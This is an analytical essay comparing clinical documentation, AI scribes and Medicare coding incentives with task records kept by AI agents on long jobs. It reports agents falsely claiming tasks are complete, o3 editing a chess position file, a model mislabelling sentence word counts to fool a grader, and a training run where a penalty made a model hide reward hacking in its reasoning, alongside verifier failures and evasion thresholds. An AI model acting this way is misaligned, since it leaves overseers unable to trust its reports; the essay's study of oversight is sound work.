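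*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) scores notes from 1 to 3 on seven qualities, including accuracy, completeness and conciseness, and averages the results. A note with an invented examination could score 1 for accuracy and 3 for everything else, and still average 2.7. Anyone choosing a scribe, or a model to summarise an agent's work, needs to see the accuracy score separately.

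A scribe's source can also have gaps. If the doctor listens to a patient's lungs without speaking, the recording won't include what the doctor heard. The scribe should leave the lung findings blank and ask the doctor about them. Filling in a complete examination anyway would repeat the template's mistake.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

An agent can falsely record that a job is complete or that its tests passed, much like the record of a throat examination that was never performed. An agent's failure rate doesn't measure how common these false claims are, because an agent can fail and report it honestly, or run out of time before it reports anything. The useful number is the share of tasks recorded as complete that really are complete.

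Wu and colleagues provide enough data to estimate this for one checked record. They took 354 runs in which Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, had worked on desktop tasks. The benchmark's own program had already determined which runs had succeeded. They then compared two verifiers that had to approve or reject the final claim of completion. One looked only at screenshots, and the other, StructAgent's own, could also examine files, web addresses and the contents of documents. They scored both with standard measures:

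```
precision = correct approvals / all approvals
recall    = correct approvals / all tasks really completed
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

| Verifier | Recall | F1 | Precision implied by the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 0.67 | 0.70 | about 0.73 |
| Structured checks | 0.81 | 0.76 | about 0.72 |

Structured checks made the verifier better at recognising finished work, whose evidence is often in a saved file that a screenshot can't show. But they did not make its approvals more trustworthy. With or without the checks, more than a quarter of the tasks it approved were incomplete.

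The improvement in F1 is also less impressive than it looks. With this model, StructAgent completed 62% of tasks overall. If the 354 runs had about the same success rate, a verifier that approved every claim would have had an F1 of 0.77, slightly higher than the structured verifier's. On the same assumption, the structured verifier approved about half of the failed runs. F1 does not directly count correct rejections of false claims, which are what an overseer most needs from a verifier.

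The verifier caught some false claims that would have fooled a person watching the screen. In one task, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no such file on the disk and kept that step pending. The agent then tried another method and produced the file.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed 100 cases in which the two verifiers disagreed partway through a task. The structured verifier was right in 63, the screenshot verifier was right in 31, and six were unclear. When the structured verifier was wrong, it had sometimes relied on an outdated result or on something that only resembled the right evidence. The researchers then examined 83 runs that had scored zero and attributed 30% of the failures to the verifier and another 30% to the planner. The most common failure was a mistake about the state of the task, such as accepting weak evidence or missing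 that a later step had undone an earlier one.

### What happens without the checking step

The cleanest way to measure a checker's value is an ablation that removes only the checker and leaves everything else unchanged. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report one. They compare the complete harness with a simpler one, so their gains also include the effects of better planning, fresh contexts and repeated attempts.

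For StructAgent, the nearest substitute is a comparison with other harnesses. Qwen3.5-27B completed 31.6% of the desktop tasks by itself, 62.2% in StructAgent, and 60.2% in Agent S3, an earlier harness in which no verifier controls the record of progress. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require a checked record. With MiniMax-M3, a stronger model, StructAgent raised the success rate only from 75.2% to 78.9%.

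Success rates may understate the checker's value, though. The benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that fails with the task recorded as pending and to one that fails but reports success. These outcomes are very different for the overseer, but none of the comparisons separates them.

Ma and colleagues' case studies show what an auditor can catch. In one task, the agent had to write a program that reproduced the output of a mystery program. The auditor removed the mystery program before testing the new one, because a program that secretly ran the original would have produced perfect output. In a drawing task, the auditor compared the times, sizes and contents of the screenshots to check that the agent hadn't submitted the same picture twice as evidence of different steps.

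An auditor is less useful when it lacks the criteria for a correct answer. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with hidden tests, the complete harness raised the average success rate from 69.7% to 77.2%. Success in data science fell from 79% to 67%, though with only 24 runs per harness in that category, the drop could be chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks depend on thresholds or conventions that the agent couldn't see, so the auditor confirmed answers to the wrong question. They also warn that an auditor may confirm an outdated state if new information from the user doesn't replace the old evidence. In the billing job, it could approve 416 invoices in euros after the finance team had identified 26 of them as Swiss.

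### An invented number, and the errors each kind of record tends to have

Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared an agent's figures with a harness's most directly. In the five runs described earlier where the agent counted a file twice, its total was off by 31 to 79. The harness's total was right in all 30 runs of that test, and a separate program that recounted five runs from the raw logs found no mistakes in the harness's figures.

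The harness was less reliable when it used a language model to extract numbers from ordinary sentences. The model invented a value of 41, which made one total 41 too high. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp later reran the extraction on the same log, all 60 numbers were correct. Anyone who investigated by repeating the extraction would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The totals on those runs were exact once the harness checked each value against the original wording. But this check can't detect a number that the model skipped, attached to the wrong file or misunderstood. It would also pass the most dangerous false entry in the billing job. If an extracting model recorded the currency of the 416 invoices as "EUR", the check would find "EUR" at line 41211, where the agent had proposed it as a guess.

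Each way of producing a record therefore has its own weak points:

| Who produces the entry | Typical false entry | Typical missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Work reported as finished too early; a figure copied or added up wrongly | Guesses, doubts and instructions it has lost |
| The harness, by fixed rules | An item counted twice; a shortened list under a heading that calls it complete | Anything that no rule covers, including reasons |
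| The harness, using a model to read the log | A value that the log doesn't contain; a guess recorded as a fact | Values the model skipped or refused to process |
| A verifier | Approval based on weak or outdated evidence | Requirements that nobody listed; finished work it failed to recognise |

Errors in the second row are the easiest to eliminate, because a fixed rule makes the same mistake every time and a programmer who finds it can correct it permanently. The other rows all involve a model's judgement, so an overseer has to keep checking them.

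### How many entries to check

An overseer who can't check every entry can check a random sample. Suppose that a share p of the entries is false. One randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen entries are all true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

```
chance of finding one = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If 5% of the entries are false, ten checks have only a 40% chance of finding one, and 59 checks have a 95% chance. The number needed rises quickly as false entries become rarer:

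| Share of entries that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Berdahl and colleagues could not confirm 47% of the examination entries they checked. At that rate, five random checks would be enough to reveal a problem. Thursday's billing record has only nine lines, so the database manager should check them all. Sampling becomes worthwhile for longer lists, such as Anthropic's list of more than 200 features, or when one person oversees many agents.

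If none of the 59 checks finds a false entry, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the entries are false. A list of 200 features could still contain several false ones, and if exactly one is false, a sample of 59 will miss it about 70% of the time. When a mistake in one entry could do serious harm, as with the Friday limit, the overseer should check that entry every time and use the random sample for the rest.

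The formula also holds only if the checker recognises every false entry they check. If they recognise only half, the share of entries that a check would reveal as false falls from p to p/2, and the overseer needs 119 checks instead of 59 when 5% of entries are false. Repeating the agent's own test is a weak check because a flawed test will pass again. A count made directly from both billing databases is a better one.

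If a false entry turns out to be template text that nobody edited, the other entries from the same template are suspect too. The overseer should check those next instead of continuing to pick entries at random.

### Sampling the transcript for what is missing

Checking the record will not reveal what the agent left out, such as an unreported guess about euros.

To find omissions, the manager has to sample events from the transcript and look for each one in the record. Sampling lines at random won't work, because by Thursday afternoon the transcript has more than 41,000 lines and the guess appears in two of them. A random sample of 59 lines would have about a 0.3% chance of including it.

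Treloar and colleagues dealt with this by having the senior clinician rate the importance of each point from the transcript of the ward round before the researchers looked for it in the notes. The order matters because someone who has already read a tidy note may decide that whatever it leaves out wasn't important.

A harness could make a similar list by fixed rules. It might select every edit to a script, every write command, every failed test and every piece of reasoning that contains a word like "assume" or "simplest". Suppose this produces 400 events from the billing job and the record wrongly omits 40 of them. The same formula applies with p as the share of events omitted (10%), so 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. At the 28% that Treloar and colleagues found on the surgical wards, ten checks would be enough.

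The guess about euros would be on that list twice, once because line 41211 contains the word "simplest" and once because the agent edited copy_invoices.py two lines later. The edit is the more dependable lead because the agent can't change the script without a tool call that the harness logs. An agent can guess without writing down its reasoning, and some providers encrypt the reasoning it does write.

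## What does keeping the record cost?

Writing and reading a record both take time that its writers and readers could spend on other things. Hospitals have worried mostly about the writing, because it takes doctors away from their patients and fills their evenings. An agent writes quickly and cheaply, so most of the burden of its record is likely to fall on the reader. At two minutes an entry, an overseer would need about two hours to check 59 entries against the transcript.

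### How long doctors spend on records

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which Sinsky and colleagues timed doctors through the working day. The doctors spent 49% of their office hours on electronic records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients, then spent another one to two hours on records in the evening.

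Later studies use the software's own logs. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2024), in *More tethered to the EHR*, followed 141 primary care doctors, whose time in the record rose from 1,227 minutes per full-time week in 2019–20 to 1,310 minutes (almost 22 hours) in 2022–23. Berg (2024), in *Primary care visits run a half hour*, reports that 307 primary care doctors spent 36 minutes in the record for every half-hour visit.

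These totals overstate the time record-keeping takes, because doctors now do much of their other work in the same software. That work includes ordering tests and answering patients, which somebody would have to do however the chart was organised. Among the doctors Arndt and colleagues followed, time spent on orders rose by 23 minutes per eight hours of clinic, and time spent on messages rose by 14 minutes.

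*Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) covers 772 primary care doctors who cut back on visits. A year later, their visits had fallen by 33% relative to other doctors', but their time in electronic health records had fallen by only 21%. The remaining visits may have been more complicated, or some record work may depend on how many patients a doctor has rather than how often they come in.

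### How copying moves the cost to the reader

With software, producing text takes almost no effort. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017) traces where the words in 23,630 hospital notes came from. ECRI (2017) reports that in a typical note, clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) found that the median clinic note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. By then, 59% of a typical follow-up note repeated the same author's previous note word for word, up from 48%. Payment rules may have encouraged some of this growth. Templates supplied 56% of the text in 2018 and copying only 15%, so a ban on copying would have left most of the text in place.

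Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from one health system and found that half of all the words had already appeared in an earlier note about the same patient. They blame the software more than the doctors, because it makes a doctor start a new note for every visit or hospital day and makes each colleague write a separate one. A fact that stays true, such as an old heart attack, is soon left in an old note that nobody opens. Pasting it into today's note keeps it visible and takes the writer a few seconds.

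Text pasted into a record takes up its readers' time. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, checked who had opened 250 hospital notes and counted about 16 views per note. If a doctor pastes in 300 words from the day before, someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds to read them, so 16 full readings take 20 minutes. Most people probably skim instead, and then they may miss the one sentence that changed.

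The amount of text gives them reason to skim. By Steinkamp and colleagues' figures, ten patients with records of median length have 691 notes between them, totaling about 43,000 words. Reading all of them would take three hours, and for about half of that time the reader would be reading text they had already seen.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, found that junior doctors in an intensive care unit wrote their longest notes on the days when they had the most notes to write, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). Copying would explain this, since cutting down yesterday's text takes longer than leaving it in. Between 2017 and 2022, the notes grew by 21% and the copied share rose from 42% to 56%. Copying may not save doctors much time overall, though. Grattan and colleagues cite research in outpatient clinics that found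 it didn't help doctors finish their charts any sooner.

Forbidding repetition would scatter information across many short notes. Notes of telephone calls repeat very little, but each contains only about 42 new words, so a reader has to open a dozen to find 500. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a single document that everyone edits, with software that keeps the old versions. This arrangement is similar to keeping a task-state record along with the transcript.

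### Templates that took no longer to fill in

A fixed format doesn't have to slow the writer down. Mehta, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *The Use of Evidence-Based, Problem-Oriented Templates as a Clinical Decision Support*, gave hospital doctors optional templates for particular medical problems. Charting time went from 30 minutes per note to 27, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.42). Quality scores rose from 37.5 to 39.0 on a nine-item scale, and notes that used three or more templates averaged 40.2.

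The doctors could skip any template that hindered them, so charting time might go up if a hospital made the templates compulsory. Mehta and colleagues also measured only the writer's time. If a template makes notes longer, as the Dutch forms did, every later reader has more to read.

### What AI scribes save

If writing is the burden, software that drafts the note should reduce it. Two randomised trials published in late 2025 tested this. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two scribes (Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot) or to their usual way of working. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 practitioners started using a third scribe, Abridge, at one of three randomly assigned times. The Abridge results below come from Consultant360's *Ambient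 AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Scribe | Change in time spent on notes | Change in exhaustion score |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −0.23 on a scale of 0 to 4 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| DAX Copilot | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Abridge | −22 minutes a day (−33 to −10) | −0.44 on a scale of 1 to 5 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

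The time savings are modest, and DAX may not save any time. Doctors used Nabla and DAX in only about 30% of visits, which must have limited the time they could save. Abridge users also appeared to work half an hour less per day outside working hours. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3% of observations, that difference shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The time saving on notes remained when they removed the most extreme 0.5%.

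Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger, non-randomised comparison with similar results. It covered more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes and 6,770 who didn't. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day (10%) on documentation, but only 13 fewer minutes in the health record overall, and no less time after hours. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

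Studies without a comparison group can make scribes look better than they are. Among 3,442 doctors described in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, scribe users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe may have saved only about 12 seconds per visit. The same caution applies to *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Choosing a better product doesn't change much. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two products, and the difference was about three minutes a day.

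The evidence that scribes reduce exhaustion is stronger than the evidence that they save time. Gong and colleagues pooled three studies and found a fall of 0.35 points in exhaustion (95% interval 0.12 to 0.58), but their pooled estimate for documentation time was not statistically significant. The clinicians knew they had a scribe, and most had volunteered to try one, so optimism may explain part of the fall. Scribes may also make the work less tiring by letting clinicians listen to a patient without typing at the same time. Clinicians whom Afshar and Baumann interviewed after the trial described less mental strain and more attention to the patient.

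Someone still has to check the draft, because doctors in the Nabla and DAX trial reported that it "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that clinicians in simulated visits spent 36% of the visit on documentation without a scribe and 11% with one, but the visits were not significantly shorter. Reviewing and editing the draft took up some of the time saved. Gong and colleagues call this the "verification burden", and none of the 21 studies they reviewed had measured it with a validated instrument.

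The clearest financial saving came from replacing older virtual scribes. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians using them in their health system fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

Doctors who stop writing notes may also lose practice at reasoning. Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026) argue in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* that trainees learn to reason by struggling to put a case into words. Their paper is an opinion piece without new data, but writing notes clearly helped the agent in the 120-file test, so the notes were worth the tokens it used to write them.

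### What the harness and the model spend

Logging takes fewer resources than any other part of keeping an agent's record. Shah and Kathrotia timed 20,000 of their transfer records, 2,500 for each of the eight kinds of movement. Seven kinds added a median delay of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds (millionths of a second). The eighth, compaction, added 81.6 microseconds because the program has to compare names and numbers in the text before and after compaction. The average record took up 524 bytes.

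By Friday morning, the billing job had produced almost 10,000 of these records, which would fill about 5 megabytes. Even if each had taken as long as a compaction record, the total delay would be less than a second.

Storing the material behind the records takes more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that screenshots for a thousand transfers would need hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. The harness can't save space by discarding the screenshots and retaking them later, because the screen will have changed.

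Checking meaning takes longer than applying fixed rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a scanner that inspects each action before it runs and adds 8.3 milliseconds, roughly 500 times the delay of a typical transfer record. Asking a language model whether a summary still contains the Friday limit takes even longer, because it needs another model call. Shah and Kathrotia don't report how long their own model checks took.

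There are few published figures for how much planning files, status updates and verifiers add to a long job. Shah and Kathrotia mention a comparison in which coding harnesses with the same model differed by up to 40 times in tokens used per solved task. Harness design therefore matters a lot, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from record-keeping.

A rough calculation for the billing job gives some idea of the scale. Assume the record is 400 tokens long and the agent rewrites it every 15 minutes for four days. Assume also that the harness calls the model 5,000 times, with 100,000 tokens of text each time.

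| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Writing the record 384 times | about 150,000 |
| Sending the record with every call | 2 million |
| Everything sent to the model | 500 million |

The model rereads the record far more than it writes it, but the record is still only 0.4% of what the model reads. If the record grew to 10,000 tokens, its share would be 10%, and the agent would have less room for the work.

Longer summaries written by a model are harder to justify. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on coding tasks in which the harness replaced old tool results with placeholders instead of having a model summarise them. The agent solved as many tasks with placeholders as with summaries, at lower cost. Placeholders work well when the agent can look up the original, as it can with a stored log.

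The computation a verifier needs depends on what it inspects. Counting the invoices in both databases takes two queries. An auditor like the one in LongHorizon-Harness may need dozens of model calls for each inspection. Checking every small step this way could take as much computation as the work itself, so it makes sense to save the full inspection for results where an error would have serious consequences.

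### The overseer's hours

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured a median log of about 11 megabytes, which would take a person around 127 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Even if nine tenths of it were formatting the reader could skip, the rest would take more than 12 hours, compared with about a minute for Thursday's nine-line billing record.

That minute doesn't include any checking. Seven of the nine lines have evidence pointers, and following them at two minutes each would take 14 minutes. Doing this once a day for each of 20 agents would take an overseer four hours and 40 minutes. Two minutes may be optimistic, since people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies usually needed four minutes or more to judge a single answer. If a company responds to the saved reading time by giving each overseer more agents, checking can quickly use up that time.

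The timing of the record also matters. In the hospitals that Payne and colleagues studied, doctors signed 29% of their notes after four in the afternoon, and other doctors read late notes less often. A harness can update the record at any hour, so it should do so just before the database manager reads it.

Records tend to get longer when their readers want different things. Nurses told Payne and colleagues that they liked detailed notes but could do without the laboratory results, while hospital leaders wanted to keep the medication list. One note had to serve all of them. With separate views, the finance team could see only the question about the 416 invoices, while the manager could see the whole record.

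### Growth and boilerplate

The findings on exhaustion don't apply to agents, because agents don't get tired of filling in forms. The findings on the growth of notes do apply, because notes grow when text is easy to produce. If the billing agent added a new copy of its record to a progress file every 15 minutes, the file would contain about 70,000 words by Saturday night. The manager would need almost five hours to read it, and nearly all of it would be repetition.

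The shared document that Steinkamp and colleagues recommend would avoid this. The agent would edit one record, the harness would store each earlier version, and the manager would see what had changed since the last visit. The Friday limit would have to stay in the record even though it never changes.

Mandatory fields are harder to fix. A harness can require text under "Risks", but boilerplate such as "standard migration risks apply" meets that requirement. The agent can repeat that phrase in all 384 versions, and after a few days the manager will stop reading the field.

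Steinkamp and colleagues found duplicated text with a program that marked any run of ten words that had appeared in an earlier note. A harness could do the same with each version of the record and compare the result with the log. If the "Risks" entry hasn't changed since Wednesday but the agent has edited copy_invoices.py since then, the manager has a reason to ask about it. The harness shouldn't reject repeated text automatically, because some risks do stay the same, and an agent that has to produce new words can rephrase the old ones.

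## What happens when the record is graded or paid for?

An agent that writes "standard migration risks apply" has only satisfied a rule against empty fields. The wording matters more if somebody pays for the entry, approves the job because of it or uses it to score the model in training, because the wording that earns the most reward may not be the most informative. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have something to gain by meeting it.

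Grading a record can make it less accurate even if nobody intends to deceive. Training makes a model produce more of whatever text preceded a high score. If a grader gives a point for every requirement marked "complete", the model will mark more requirements complete, whether or not its work has improved. American medicine has paid for entries in records for decades, and researchers have checked some of those entries against independent evidence.

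### Payment by the item

American doctors' pay for a visit used to depend partly on how many items the note contained. In the 1990s, Medicare, the government insurer for older people, issued guidelines that required a complete review of systems to cover at least ten body systems. The doctor had to write out the relevant ones but could cover the rest with a phrase such as "all other systems negative". The highest payment for an emergency visit normally required a complete review.

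This helps explain why Berdahl's team found emergency notes that listed 14 systems when the recordings supported five. A note with five systems would have earned less for the same visit. The study didn't test whether payment was the motive, though, and its doctors were trainees, who normally receive a salary. The payment rule would have influenced them mostly through templates and what senior doctors taught them to write.

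Altman and colleagues describe how, in January 2021, Medicare reduced the need for a specific number of items in office notes and began to judge visits by their medical complexity. A doctor no longer gains by adding a throat examination to a note about stomach pain. But the doctor also records the complexity, and so now has a reason to make the case sound difficult.

Counting completed checklists can go wrong in the same way. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose own data showed 100% compliance with the checklist used before the first cut. No team performed every item, and the average was four out of 13. Staff may have ticked the list in good faith because the team had paused and talked, but managers could still learn almost nothing from the 100% figure about what happened in the operating room.

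The feature list for the billing job has a similar weakness. Its invoice entry lists three steps but has only one "passes" field, so an agent that counted only one of the two databases could still set it to "true".

### Diagnoses that raise the payment

Much larger sums depend on diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers receive a fixed amount for each patient they cover. Medicare pays more for sicker patients so insurers don't avoid them. It judges how sick each patient is from the diagnoses insurers submit. In traditional Medicare, most payments depend on the procedure, so doctors gain little by recording an extra diagnosis.

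MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, shows how much one entry can be worth. In 2022, an insurer would have received $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with diabetes, and $11,630, or 45% more, if it also reported that he had vascular disease. Each of the 20 most common conditions adds about $3,400 a year on average.

A patient's risk score predicts their costs and sets the payment to their insurer. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates that patients in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. An earlier UT News article on their work, *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), reports that the highest scores came from the most integrated insurers, such as those owned by doctors. At those insurers, the people who write the diagnoses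 share in the money.

MedPAC projects that private plans' scores for 2026 will be about 10% too high. Medicare cuts all of them by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion. The commission attributes another $57 billion to private plans attracting patients who cost less than their scores predict.

Insurers dispute the estimate. *MedPAC*, a memo by Buck (2026) for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC's method assumes that people of the same age, sex, type of residence and eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) are about equally ill in both systems. If private plans enrolled sicker people within those groups, the commission would count real illness as extra coding. However, several recent studies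 using other methods produced slightly higher estimates than MedPAC's, so a figure as low as 2% looks doubtful.

Companies also differ widely from the average. In 2024, 16% of patients in private plans belonged to plans whose extra coding was smaller than Medicare's standard cut, so the cut left those plans worse off. Eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's. A company that reports more diagnoses can offer better benefits and attract more customers, which puts pressure on its competitors to report more too. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts to curb costs* quotes MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran on the "irresistible incentives to play the game".

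Companies that buy agents could create similar pressure. If they choose agents by the share of jobs each reports as complete, an agent that overstates its completion rate will win customers from a more candid one.

### Real illness that nobody used to record

Not all of this extra coding is fraud. If the 80-year-old man does have vascular disease, and his doctor treated it for years without recording it, the new entry is true and may help the next doctor. If the insurer inferred the disease from one doubtful test, the entry may be false, but the payment is the same. MedPAC says it often can't distinguish fraud from more complete recording with the data available.

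Private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate chronic kidney disease 56% more often. Oseran and colleagues (2025) used laboratory data to estimate how common several conditions were, and found that diabetes was more common in private plans but obesity and moderate chronic kidney disease were not.

The additional entries in that comparison may be accurate. Doctors leave chronic kidney disease off most affected patients' problem lists, as described earlier, so an insurer could report 56% more cases without inventing any. The diabetes figures are more suspicious. Private plans reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare and diabetes with complications far more often, and they used to be paid more for the more serious diagnosis.

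Medicare can overpay insurers even when the diagnoses they record are true. It sets the price of each diagnosis from the costs of patients in traditional Medicare, where doctors leave many illnesses off the record. The prices of recorded illnesses therefore include the cost of treating the unrecorded ones. An insurer that records everything receives these inflated prices, plus separate payments for the illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare would have left out.

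An overseer could make the same mistake with agents. Suppose that, in past migrations, jobs with ten or more listed risks usually ran into trouble. If the developer then rewards agents for listing risks, a job that is going well may list 15, all true but most of them trivial. The overseer can no longer use the number of risks to decide which job needs attention.

### AI scribes and the bill

AI scribes could raise bills in two ways. They may record a condition that the doctor discussed but would have been too busy to write down, or they may suggest a profitable diagnosis that nobody mentioned. A rise in total billing after a hospital adopts scribes isn't enough to tell these apart, and some of the rise may come from doctors seeing slightly more patients, as scribe users did in Mass General Brigham's comparison.

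A better test would compare the billing level per visit for doctors with and without scribes, then check whether the added diagnoses appear in the recordings. If the doctor and the patient discussed a condition, the scribe has recorded real work. If the condition appears only in the note, somebody should ask where it came from. This test works only if the hospital keeps the recordings, because an auditor with only the note would see a well-documented diagnosis in both cases.

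### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Developers grade models constantly during training, and in one case Google applied a grade to text it hadn't meant to grade. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The run wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results:

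| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, but the solutions suggested that they had increased. If the 26% rise roughly matches the increase in shortcuts, the number not mentioned in the reasoning grew about fourfold.

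Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the drop in the first run probably came from the penalty and not from training in general. One small run can't establish how large the effect would be in another model.

This result concerns reasoning text, and applying it to task-state records is an inference. Records may be easier to distort, because a model uses its reasoning to do the work and leaving something out may make the work harder, while it can drop a line from a record without that difficulty. But records are also easier to check, because an overseer can compare them with the tool calls in the transcript and has no independent log of the model's thinking to compare with its reasoning text.

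### Writing for the grader

Agents have also altered the evidence that determines their score. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test by Palisade Research in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

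That file recorded the game, and editing it changed the official state without playing a better move. But o3 never won normally, so it had no honest way to meet the instruction, and both models are now old. We can't tell from this test how often a current agent would mark an unfinished requirement as done when it could finish the work instead.

A smaller example is closer to an ordinary false entry. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate, then put a number in brackets after each sentence. The first three sentences are labeled 12, 18 and 12 but contain 11, 19 and 20 words. The labels were of no use to the letter's reader, and OpenAI interprets them as an attempt to trick the grader.

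In the billing job, an agent that hadn't moved the payments could get the job approved by marking them as done. It could also narrow the goal from "all billing data" to "all invoices", or delete the payments from the checklist. A harness that controls the goal and the checklist can prevent the last two. The false "done" is harder to prevent because somebody has to check the payments.

### Rewarding confession separately

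OpenAI's post also describes a way to reward honesty without penalizing the model for it. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", a structured report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction and limit the answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. These parts closely resemble the limits, progress and open problems in a task-state record.

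A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it broke a rule. After writing the letter, for example, the model admitted that it had not followed the word counts. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds.

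OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If half of the answers had broken an instruction, the model would have concealed or missed 8.8% of its violations, and a larger share if violations were rarer.

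In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. As training continued, the weak judge's scores for the answers rose, while a stronger evaluator found they were getting worse. The confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed almost every time it had failed to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth and pointing to the evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

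This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on a limited scale. Confessions also don't stop the bad behaviour. Most failures to confess happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake, and rewarding honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't detected.

A report on a long job, unlike one on a single answer, may come after the agent's context has been compacted. On Thursday, the billing agent's context still shows that it guessed the euros, so the agent could report this as a judgement call. By Saturday, the compacted summary may state the guess as fact, and an honest confession would repeat it. It would be safer to ask for a confession on Thursday and store it where later summaries can't change it.

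Developers would also have to keep the two rewards separate in practice. If a company rejects every job that includes a candid confession, and then trains the next model on the jobs that customers accepted, the model will still lose its reward for being candid.

### When a false entry pays

A little arithmetic shows how much checking an incentive to lie would require. Suppose that a false entry earns an extra reward g if nobody catches it and costs L if somebody does, and that the chance of being caught is q. Then:

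```
expected gain = (1 − q) × g − q × L

a false entry pays when   (1 − q) × g > q × L
which is the same as      q < g / (g + L)
```

With g = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 1/5, so false entries yield an average net gain only if the overseer catches fewer than 20% of them.

| Loss if caught, when g = 1 | Share the overseer has to catch |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% |
| 4 | more than 20% |
| 9 | more than 10% |
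| 99 | more than 1% |

The model counts false entries caught, and a checker may miss some of the false entries they check. With L = 4, a checker who recognises only half of the false entries has to check more than 40% of all entries. On a list of 200 features, that is more than 80 checks instead of 40.

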